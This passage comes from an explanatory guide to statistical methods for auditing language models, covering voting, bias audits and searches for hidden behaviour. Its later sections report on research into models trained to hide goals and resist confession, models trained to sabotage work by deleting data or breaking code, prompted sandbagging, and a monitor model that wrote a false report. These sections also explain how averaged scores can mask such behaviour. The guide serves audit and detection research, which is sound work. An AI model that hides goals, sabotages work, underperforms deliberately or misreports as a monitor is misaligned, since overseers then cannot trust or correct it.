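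The same model had voted on 31 of these 33 tests in an earlier experiment and chose the same version every time, yet its verdicts showed no skill at predicting the winner. Within-prompt correlations were between 0.34 and 0.51, so by the formula for effective runs, 16 votes carried about as much information as two or three independent ones.

Human agreement was no better as a standard. Fifteen practitioners experienced in A/B testing judged 50 of the tests and agreed with one another fairly well (kappa = 0.53), but their majority picked the real winner in only 24. Squoosh has a commercial interest in the product it was testing, but these results are not favorable to the product.

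### Where voting raises accuracy

Voting works well when single runs make scattered mistakes but the right answer is the most probable one on most questions. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares single runs with votes over 512 runs. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with smaller sets of stored runs. The table gives some of their results on difficult mathematics and science questions, all from reasoning models.

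| Study | Model and benchmark | One run | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |
| Fu and colleagues | DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Iwase and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% | 76.0% |
| Iwase and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% |
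| Iwase and colleagues | Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9.1% | 14.2% |

These gains are much larger than those in Bahuguna's study, even on the same benchmark. Voting also helped on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where single runs were usually wrong, because the right answer could still win a plurality. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's majorities on that benchmark were wrong, and so were 86% of Ministral's.

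Extra runs can add little accuracy when a model is already nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 250 questions that require facts from several documents. Going from one run to twenty raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question. A second model chose the final answer, so this was not a plain majority vote.

Agreement between runs can reduce the number of runs needed even when it is a weak guide to the truth. In simulations on Ding's data, stopping once the runs agreed used 60% fewer runs and gave the same error rate.

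### Using known answers to check agreement

To find out whether agreement reliably indicates correctness on a particular task, the auditor needs questions with known answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) ran such a check on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with finance questions in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They reworded, reordered or otherwise altered each question and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

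Answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest, so consistency was a useful sign of correctness. But the consistent group still contained 60% of all errors, mainly because it contained 90% of the answers. Requiring perfect consistency would have removed few of these errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring the error rate on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field.

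The auditor can use the binomial distribution to limit how often stable majorities are likely to be wrong, counting questions instead of runs. The auditor first sets an agreement threshold, such as nine votes out of ten, then draws a random sample of questions that meet it, finds the right answers from an outside source and counts the wrong majorities. To conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such majorities are wrong, the auditor needs 59 questions with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two.

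An auditor who tries several thresholds on one labelled sample and keeps the best will underestimate the error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that uses human-labelled cases to set a threshold that limits the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives, at a stated confidence level. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the case to a person.

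The labelled questions must resemble those in the audit. *SCOPE* (2026), which gives a similar guarantee for judges that compare two answers, requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, as they are when both are drawn at random from the same source. The same threshold can give different error rates on different tasks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), when a judge assigned its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong in 24 of 1,155 cases (2.1%) on one benchmark and 9 of 138 (6.5%) on another.

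Formal guarantees can also fail in practice. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used 500 labelled cases to set thresholds that should have met a target level of agreement with people in 90% of trials. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, its best method met the target 94.8% of the time on one dataset but only 51.6% on another.

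## Bias audits that vary wording, order and answer format

A bias audit usually tests for a difference between two conditions, such as the same CV under two names. Suppose the auditor asks the model whether to interview the candidate, and it answers yes in eight of ten runs under the first name and in four of ten under the second. By majority vote, the model would interview the first candidate and reject the second, but the difference is not statistically significant.

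### Comparing votes under two names

Fisher's exact test is the counterpart of the binomial test for comparing two conditions. It treats the total number of yes answers, here 12, as fixed. If the name makes no difference, the yes answers are equally likely to fall in any 12 of the 20 runs. There are C(20, 12) = 125,970 ways to choose those runs, and 10,695 of them put eight or more in the first ten runs. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.085, and the two-sided p-value is 0.17.

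As with Yagubyan's two judges, separate binomial tests cannot show whether two results differ from each other; that takes a direct comparison. Nine yes answers out of ten are significant (p = 0.021) and seven out of ten are not (p = 0.34), but the p-value for the difference between them is 0.58. The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* describes inferring a difference from one significant and one non-significant result as a common mistake in applied research.

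Small trials have even less power to compare two prompts than to test one. With ten runs under each name, counts of 8 and 2 differ significantly (p = 0.023), but counts of 8 and 3 do not (p = 0.070). If q is really 0.8 under one name and 0.4 under the other, the test detects the difference in only 25% of audits, and 80% power takes just under 30 runs per name. Smaller differences require many more runs. Distinguishing a q of 0.6 from a fixed baseline of 0.5 takes about 194 runs, but distinguishing 0.6 under one name from 0.5 under another takes about 400 under each, because both counts vary by chance.

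### Comparing whole outputs

If the model writes free text, reducing each answer to a verdict discards most of it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the full outputs instead:

1. The auditor runs the original prompt k times and the changed prompt k times.
2. Software converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar any two outputs are.
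3. The auditor collects the similarities between outputs of the original prompt, and separately those between outputs of the original and the changed prompt. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, measures how far apart the two collections are.
4. The software shuffles all 2k outputs between the two prompts many times and recalculates the divergence. As in Kübler and colleagues' permutation test, the p-value depends on how many shuffles give a result at least as large as the original one.

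The software shuffles outputs and not similarities because each output contributes to many similarities, which are therefore not independent.

Rauba and colleagues added role instructions, such as "Act as a doctor", to a healthcare question. None of the four medical roles changed GPT-4's outputs significantly. Of the four other roles, the comedian and the conference reviewer changed them significantly, but the child and the robot from the future did not.

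A non-significant result means only that the chosen embedding shows no clear change. When the researchers repeated the role experiment with four embedding models, none of the four medical roles produced a significant change with one model, but all four did with each of the other three. A significant result does not show whether the change favours anyone.

Fisher's test is the better choice for audits with two verdicts. Suppose the original prompt gives A half of the time, the changed prompt always gives A, and two outputs count as similar if their verdicts match. Two runs of the original prompt match half of the time, and so do a run of the original prompt and a run of the changed one. The two sets of similarities therefore look almost the same, and a test that compares them will probably miss the change. With ten runs of each prompt, Fisher's test compares 5 A verdicts with 10 and gives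 a p-value of 0.033.

### Separating the name from the edit

With enough runs, any of these tests can detect an unimportant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked LLaMA-3-8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each prompt, the model answered yes 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% of the time to the second. One description of the second prompt also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole difference. About 240 runs per prompt would usually make a difference of this size statistically significant.

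Their remedy is to compare the new prompt with a set of wordings that the auditor considers equivalent. The auditor estimates q for each wording and reports a difference only if the new prompt's q differs from the nearest of these estimates by more than a chosen margin. With a fixed number of runs per wording, adding wordings lowers the test's power, because one of the estimates is more likely to fall near the new prompt's by chance.

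Bias audits need a similar control, because changing a name or a pronoun also changes the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, its answers changed on 14.1%.

Yang and colleagues then revisited an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. That study used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and four kinds of edit. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text, because paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. Only 5 of 120 tests on two Llama models were significant after a Bonferroni correction. All five concerned "colorful" language on the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

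Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt were a much weaker control than paraphrasing. The edit had a larger effect than the variation between identical runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. But in 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

These results do not show that gender has no effect on the models' answers. The dataset was small, and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, which would make the control too strict. Counting changed answers also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. If changing the gender alters 15% of answers, always to women's disadvantage, the model is biased even if paraphrasing alters just as many answers, with changes in both directions.

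Measuring how far and in which direction the log-odds of an answer shift can reveal effects that are barely visible in counts of changed answers. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clearly significant effect. But the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrases, because the model strongly favored one answer for most biographies. Calculating log-odds requires the model's token probabilities, which many providers do not release.

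Asking for a number can also reveal differences too small to change a verdict. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model answered once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

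However, the versions differed in descriptive words as well as in name, title and pronouns. The male ones contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". On 300 résumés with the same descriptive words in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate for three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but for only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

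### Wording and task in BiAxisBias

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much an audit's result depends on its prompts. They gave eight models 200 statements expressing stereotypes, 20 in each of ten categories such as age, religion and disability. Each statement appeared in 401 templates that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the source of the opinion and the emotional tone, which produced 641,600 responses. The bias score is the share of answers that endorse the stereotype.

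One experiment varied only the wording of the question, for example "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" Across five such wordings, the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Five wordings give an answer more chances to change than three identical runs, so Gan and colleagues compared three different wordings with three runs of one wording on 320 combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of combinations on average when the wording varied, compared with 6.3% when it stayed the same.

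Identical runs thus produced 60% as many changes as different wordings, although all runs used temperature zero. The extra effect of wording was 4.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 7.47 if the 320 combinations count as independent. Allowing for similarities within each model and within each statement widens the interval to −2.38 to 11.06, so the evidence that other models and statements would show the same effect is weak.

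Changing the task had larger effects. The researchers presented the same statements in the style of four existing bias tests, and in 9 of the 28 pairs of models, which model had the higher bias score depended on the test. GPT-5.4 scored 7 points lower than LLaMA-3 70B on one test and 24 points higher on another. For five of the nine pairs, there was strong evidence that each model scored higher than the other on at least one test.

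Gan and colleagues also tested how best to allocate 200 responses per model. They repeatedly sampled small audits from the existing data and compared each audit's score with the average over 18 conditions and 360 templates.

| How the audit uses 200 responses | Average error | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Templates from 4 conditions | 6.28 points | 12.1% |
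| Templates from 9 conditions | 3.80 points | 8.1% |
| Templates from all 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |
| Random templates and statements | 1.86 points | 4.8% |

The one-template audit covers every statement, so its error comes almost entirely from the choice of template. Random coverage was about as good as a careful division among conditions, so the advice is easy to follow. As in the budget formula for prompts and runs, variety helps more than repetition. The comparison somewhat favours broad coverage, because the small audits and the reference average use the same templates. It does not show how well either approach would predict a model's behaviour in untested conditions.

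### Swapping the order of the options

A model that always picks the first option produces a unanimous vote. In the original CV example, with CV A listed first, it picks A in all ten runs, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.002. With 50 runs the p-value is about 2 in a quadrillion. The test correctly rejects q = 0.5 for this prompt, but the result provides no information about the candidates, because the model would have picked whichever CV was listed first.

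After the auditor swaps the CVs, the model picks B in all ten runs, so A's total is 10 of 20. The auditor can use Fisher's test to compare the votes for A in the two orders and detect an effect of position. A separate binomial test on A's combined votes can detect a preference for A, because an equal number of runs in each order cancels a simple habit of picking the first or the second option.

| A listed first | A listed second | p-value for position | p-value for preference |
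|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the model may have a preference, a position effect or both, and 20 runs are too few to tell.

The auditor can also randomise the order in each run, but then has to record both the winning candidate and its position to avoid the ambiguity in Yagubyan's position-bias result.

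Swapping the order of the candidates does not recover a preference hidden by a strong position effect. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A. Without a position effect, it picks A 62% of the time, and about 130 runs would usually detect this. If being listed first also adds 4 to a candidate's log-odds and being listed second subtracts 4, the model picks A 98.9% of the time when A is first and 2.9% when A is second. Across both orders, it picks A 50.9% of the time on average, and detecting the same preference would take roughly 1,800 runs.

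### Forced choices and ties

Chen and Xiao tested models on 41,717 CV comparisons, in both orders, with instructions that forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. The models mostly chose the first CV under one set of instructions and mostly declared ties under another, because the position effect matters most when a model cannot call a tie.

The forced choices also reflected the length of each CV. Only one CV in each pair had a section on activities and interests. Models chose that CV 64.8% of the time when the section was culturally neutral and 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when it suggested a particular background. The models mostly favoured the longer CV, but an auditor who saw only the second set of figures might conclude that they favoured all five groups.

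If every pair appeared in both orders, a model that always picked the first CV would choose each candidate half of the time, so position alone cannot explain the selection ratio of 0.39 between other candidates and Anglo ones. A slight preference for some of the text could explain it, because a forced choice at temperature zero can turn a tiny difference in scores into the same answer every time. When the models scored each CV out of 100, any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points.

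An auditor should use the answer format that matches the model's intended use. If an employer's software makes the model choose between two candidates, the auditor should test forced choices, and the position effect is itself a fault that will affect applicants. If the software scores applicants one at a time, a bias that appears only in forced comparisons may never affect them.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

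Answer format might explain why bias audits often disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models allocate charitable aid among appeals that differed in the claimant's name. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked appeals side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 basic applications in each field and 40 names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the applications differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

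The reversal did not appear. The table gives the main effects. In every row except the last, positive numbers mean an advantage for Black candidates over White ones.

| Measurement | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
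| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |
| Advantage of being listed first, ranking | 0.11 positions | 0.03 to 0.18 |

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, although two of the rating comparisons would have been significant without it. Lukk found a rating advantage of 0.090 points for Black claimants, about twice the advantage found here in hiring. Measured in standard deviations, the first-position effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the difference was not significant.

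The evidence against a ranking penalty is good only for hiring. After adding 600 sets of applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a hiring penalty above 0.052 positions, which is smaller than Lukk's largest penalty, 0.067. In lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively. Consistent with this, the smallest planted disparity that the analysis clearly detected in the triage rankings was 0.25, which it estimated as 0.19. The study also allowed ties, so it does not rule out a reversal when models must rank candidates in strict order.

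When the researchers reworded the rating instructions as a check, Black candidates falsely appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one version. A flaw in how the software paired names with applications had given Black names weaker applications on average, so more runs would only have made the false result more statistically significant. Once the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to 0.01 points.

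Answer format also affected the results when Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models recognised the audit. They showed each model an earlier request and offered five possible purposes, including a fairness test. The models chose that option for 70% of the disguised audits, but also for 74% of control requests that contained no comparison between groups. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised audits as fairness tests, so the list of options had mostly suggested the answer.

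### Many pairs or many runs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran each profile once per model instead of repeating runs on the same profiles. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs of profiles at temperature zero, answering yes or no to advancing each candidate. The study applied McNemar's test to the pairs in which the two profiles got different answers.

| Model | Only the White candidate advanced | Only the Black candidate advanced | Gap in favour of White candidates |
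|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |

The first three gaps are highly significant, and the last two are not. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White candidates, but the study includes only one earlier model, so it offers limited evidence that newer models generally differ from older ones.

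Repeating one pair could not have revealed these gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, so an auditor who ran one pair a hundred times would most likely have found no difference. If the pair did show a difference, it had about a one in three chance of favouring the Black candidate, against the overall trend. Detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 1,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 8,000 for GPT-4o-mini.

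Running each prompt only once also makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-oss-120b treated the two candidates differently in 12% of pairs, almost equally often in each direction. This could mean that the names strongly affect individual decisions in ways that cancel out, or that the model's answers vary between identical runs. An auditor could find out by rerunning a few hundred profiles unchanged and comparing the rate of changed decisions with the 12%.

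Adding more pairs also does not reduce errors that all the pairs share. Every profile used the same instructions and answer format, and *BiAxisBias* shows how far a single template can move a score. The study's intervals account for similarities between pairs from the same job posting but not for the repeated use of the same names, so they may understate how much the gaps would change with a different list of names.

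## Audits for hidden or rare behaviour

An auditor searching for hidden behaviour may not know what the fault is, and most runs may look normal even when the model has one. In a bias audit, by contrast, the auditor knows which bias to look for, and nearly every run counts for one side or the other.

A majority vote suits a test of whether a model leans towards A or B, because a run that gives B is evidence against a lean towards A. In a search for hidden behaviour, a run that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an investigation identifies a model's hidden goal 13% of the time if there is one, and raises a false alarm 2% of the time if there is none. If one of five investigations reports a goal, the vote is 4–1 against, yet the five results together raise the odds of a hidden goal about fourfold. This is because a report is 6.5 times as probable with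 a hidden goal as without one, while an investigation that reports nothing is 0.89 times as probable.

The table compares the majority formula with a rule that accepts any hit.

| Investigations | A majority finds the goal | At least one finds it | At least one false alarm if there is no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 75% | 18% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 94% | 33% |

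If an auditor flags a model whenever at least one investigation reports a hidden goal, a single false alarm is enough to flag it. If one model in twenty has a hidden goal and the auditor investigates each model ten times, fewer than one in five of the flagged models will actually have one.

Each finding therefore needs a separate test. The auditor writes prompts aimed at the reported behaviour and runs them on the suspect model and on a comparison model. If the behaviour appears in 5 of 20 new runs on the suspect model and in none of 20 on the comparison model, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.024. An auditor who tests ten findings and applies a Bonferroni correction would need to see the behaviour in at least 7 of 20 runs on the suspect model and none on the comparison model.

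### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic described three AI agents that audit other models. One of them, the investigator, tries to uncover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep that goal secret. It can chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Single investigations succeeded 13% of the time, partly because the agent fixated on its early hypotheses.

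The researchers then ran many investigations in parallel and passed the findings to an outer agent, which raised the success rate to 42%. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, this "super-agent" started from 10 randomly chosen reports, and each investigation took three to eight hours.

A majority vote over ten such reports would almost never have succeeded. If the reports were independent, at least one would have named the goal 75% of the time, so the outer agent apparently often had the right answer available but failed to choose it. Extra runs help with finding a correct hypothesis, but not with recognising it.

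The researchers measured the 42% on one target model, which they also used while developing the agent. Results on other behaviours were uneven. A second agent, which writes tests for a behaviour that the researchers specify, succeeded in 88% of runs and failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent searched for unspecified faults and found 7 of 10 implanted ones. According to Boyer, it tried each of 255 starting instructions twice and kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A person still had to review its output.

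### Sixteen runs per model in AuditBench

For a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. These combinations gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

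An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses about the behaviour implanted in the model. Another language model decides whether any of the ten matches the actual behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Sixteen runs are enough to distinguish a tool that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails. The table shows results for one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and activation oracles describe that activity in words. In scaffolded text completion, another model writes up to 100 varied openings for the target to continue.

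| Tools | Successes in 16 runs | 95% Wilson interval | p-value against chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | 1% to 28% | |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 | 28% to 72% | 0.015 |
| Activation oracles | 14 | 64% to 97% | 0.000007 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 | 72% to 99% | below 0.000001 |

The intervals are wide, and even the difference between 8 and 14 successes is not quite significant (p = 0.054). Sheshadri and colleagues present the autoencoder result as a case study of a tool that makes the difference. That result is for one of 672 combinations of a model and an added tool, and it would no longer be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all of them. The results for the other two tools in the table would remain significant.

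These p-values compare one tool with another. Testing whether a single tool beats chance is harder, because the question is open-ended and it is not obvious how often an agent that had learned nothing about the model would name the right behaviour. The agent has ten guesses, and flattery is an obvious one to include. If an uninformed agent succeeds in 1% of runs, two successes in 16 runs are significant (one-sided p = 0.011), but if it succeeds in 25%, eight are needed (p = 0.027). An auditor could estimate this baseline without new runs by scoring the guesses about each model against the other models' behaviours.

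The scoring can also be too harsh, because Llama already had quirks before the training. An agent may report one of these and fail because it was not the implanted quirk.

Each set of tools has 896 runs. If these were independent, they would give its success rate to within about three percentage points. But runs on the same model tend to have the same result. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in only 17 of 64. For claims about other models, the independent units are therefore the 56 targets, just as prompts are the units in an audit across prompts. If two runs on the same target have a correlation of 0.5, the 896 runs provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Even that figure is too high, because four targets share each behaviour and all 56 share a base model.

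Success rates depended heavily on how the target model was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 58.0% of all runs, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. It reached 86.6% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Someone who tested only the first kind of model would have overrated the tool, however many runs they made.

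### What zero hits rule out

If each run succeeds with probability q, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a hit | 5 | 16 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on q | 45% | 17% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

After n runs without a hit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is close to 3/n when n is large. After 16 such runs, a success rate of one in six is still plausible. An auditor who wants to rule out a rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 runs without a hit.

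In AuditBench, q is the rate at which investigations succeed, which can be far lower than the rate at which the model misbehaves. For example, one model had an implanted tendency to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Failed investigations are also weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If a single investigation finds the goal 13% of the time, 16 investigations will all miss it 11% of the time, and it takes 22 to bring this below 5%.

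The bound also covers only the kind of prompts the auditor used. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. No number of runs will reveal this if the prompts never mention Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues write that the agent "cannot identify something it never observes." Another tool had the target write messages as if it were the user, starting from many contexts, and some of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

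### An audit of overt saboteurs

A summary of many runs can look clean even when some of the runs contain hits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. They added two benign models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 starting instructions, along with average scores and a written report. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

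The automated agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three. For the other two, the scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of them. In a hypothetical case where 21 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. Many of the real transcripts, including those from the benign models, also showed milder misbehaviour that masked the difference.

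The researcher found the remaining saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and classified all five models correctly. In effect, the researcher looked for any hit and then tried to confirm it. Confirmation mattered because one of the benign models had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher looked for more clear sabotage by that model, could not substantiate any, and put the chance that it was a saboteur below 50%.

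If a person had checked every transcript from a model and found no sabotage, the upper bound on the rate of sabotage in such transcripts would be 0.14%. Transcripts from the same starting instruction are probably alike, so counting the 700 instructions instead is safer and gives an upper bound of 0.43%. A report that doesn't mention sabotage isn't enough to support either bound, because two of these reports omitted sabotage that was in the transcripts.

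With only three saboteurs, the audit provides little information about how often the automated agent would succeed on its own. The Clopper–Pearson interval for one success in three is 1% to 91%. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than any of the five.

### Testing for scores below chance

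Reading transcripts may not expose a model that deliberately underperforms slightly, because each bad answer could be an honest mistake. The auditor then has to rely on counts of bad answers. Cacioli (2026, *Below-Chance Blindness*) tried a method psychologists use to detect faked memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score at about chance. A score well below chance suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

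The study used questions with ten options, so the chance baseline was 10%. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, were told to underperform deliberately and then answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. For each of the 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli planned a one-sided exact binomial test at a significance level of 0.01/12, or 0.000833. Cacioli would count the idea as supported if at least three combinations were significantly below chance. All of this was fixed before the data were collected.

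None of the 12 results was below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, or 78 right answers out of 500, and significance required 29 or fewer. The paper claims the test has high power for accuracies of 6% or less, but a model with a true accuracy of exactly 6% would get 29 or fewer right only 47% of the time. At a true accuracy of 4%, the power is about 98%.

Every score was above 10%, so limited power does not explain the result. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it, but largely by answering E or F (58% of its answers). A model that picks a letter regardless of the question will score near chance, not below it. When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the least likely answer, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, or about 4 of 167 questions (p = 0.0001). The test can therefore detect a model avoiding correct answers, but a model can underperform without avoiding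 them.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved the options of 2,000 questions to new positions to test whether their original order had caused Llama's preference for E and F. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the change and 49.9% after it, so the preference was for the position or the letter, not the text.

The result was much less clear for individual questions. Llama repeated its original letter on only 37% of questions, short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a position habit. Taking the most frequent of five answers at temperature 0.7 lowered the figure to 18%. On average, the winning answer had less than half of the five votes, so it could easily change by chance. The pooled counts for each letter remained stable.

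The follow-up also exposed a weakness in the below-chance test. Llama scored 72.1% on questions whose right answer was now E and 4.3% on those whose right answer was A. An auditor who saw only the questions with answer A might conclude that the model could identify the right answers and was avoiding them. The more likely reason for the low score is that it rarely chose A.
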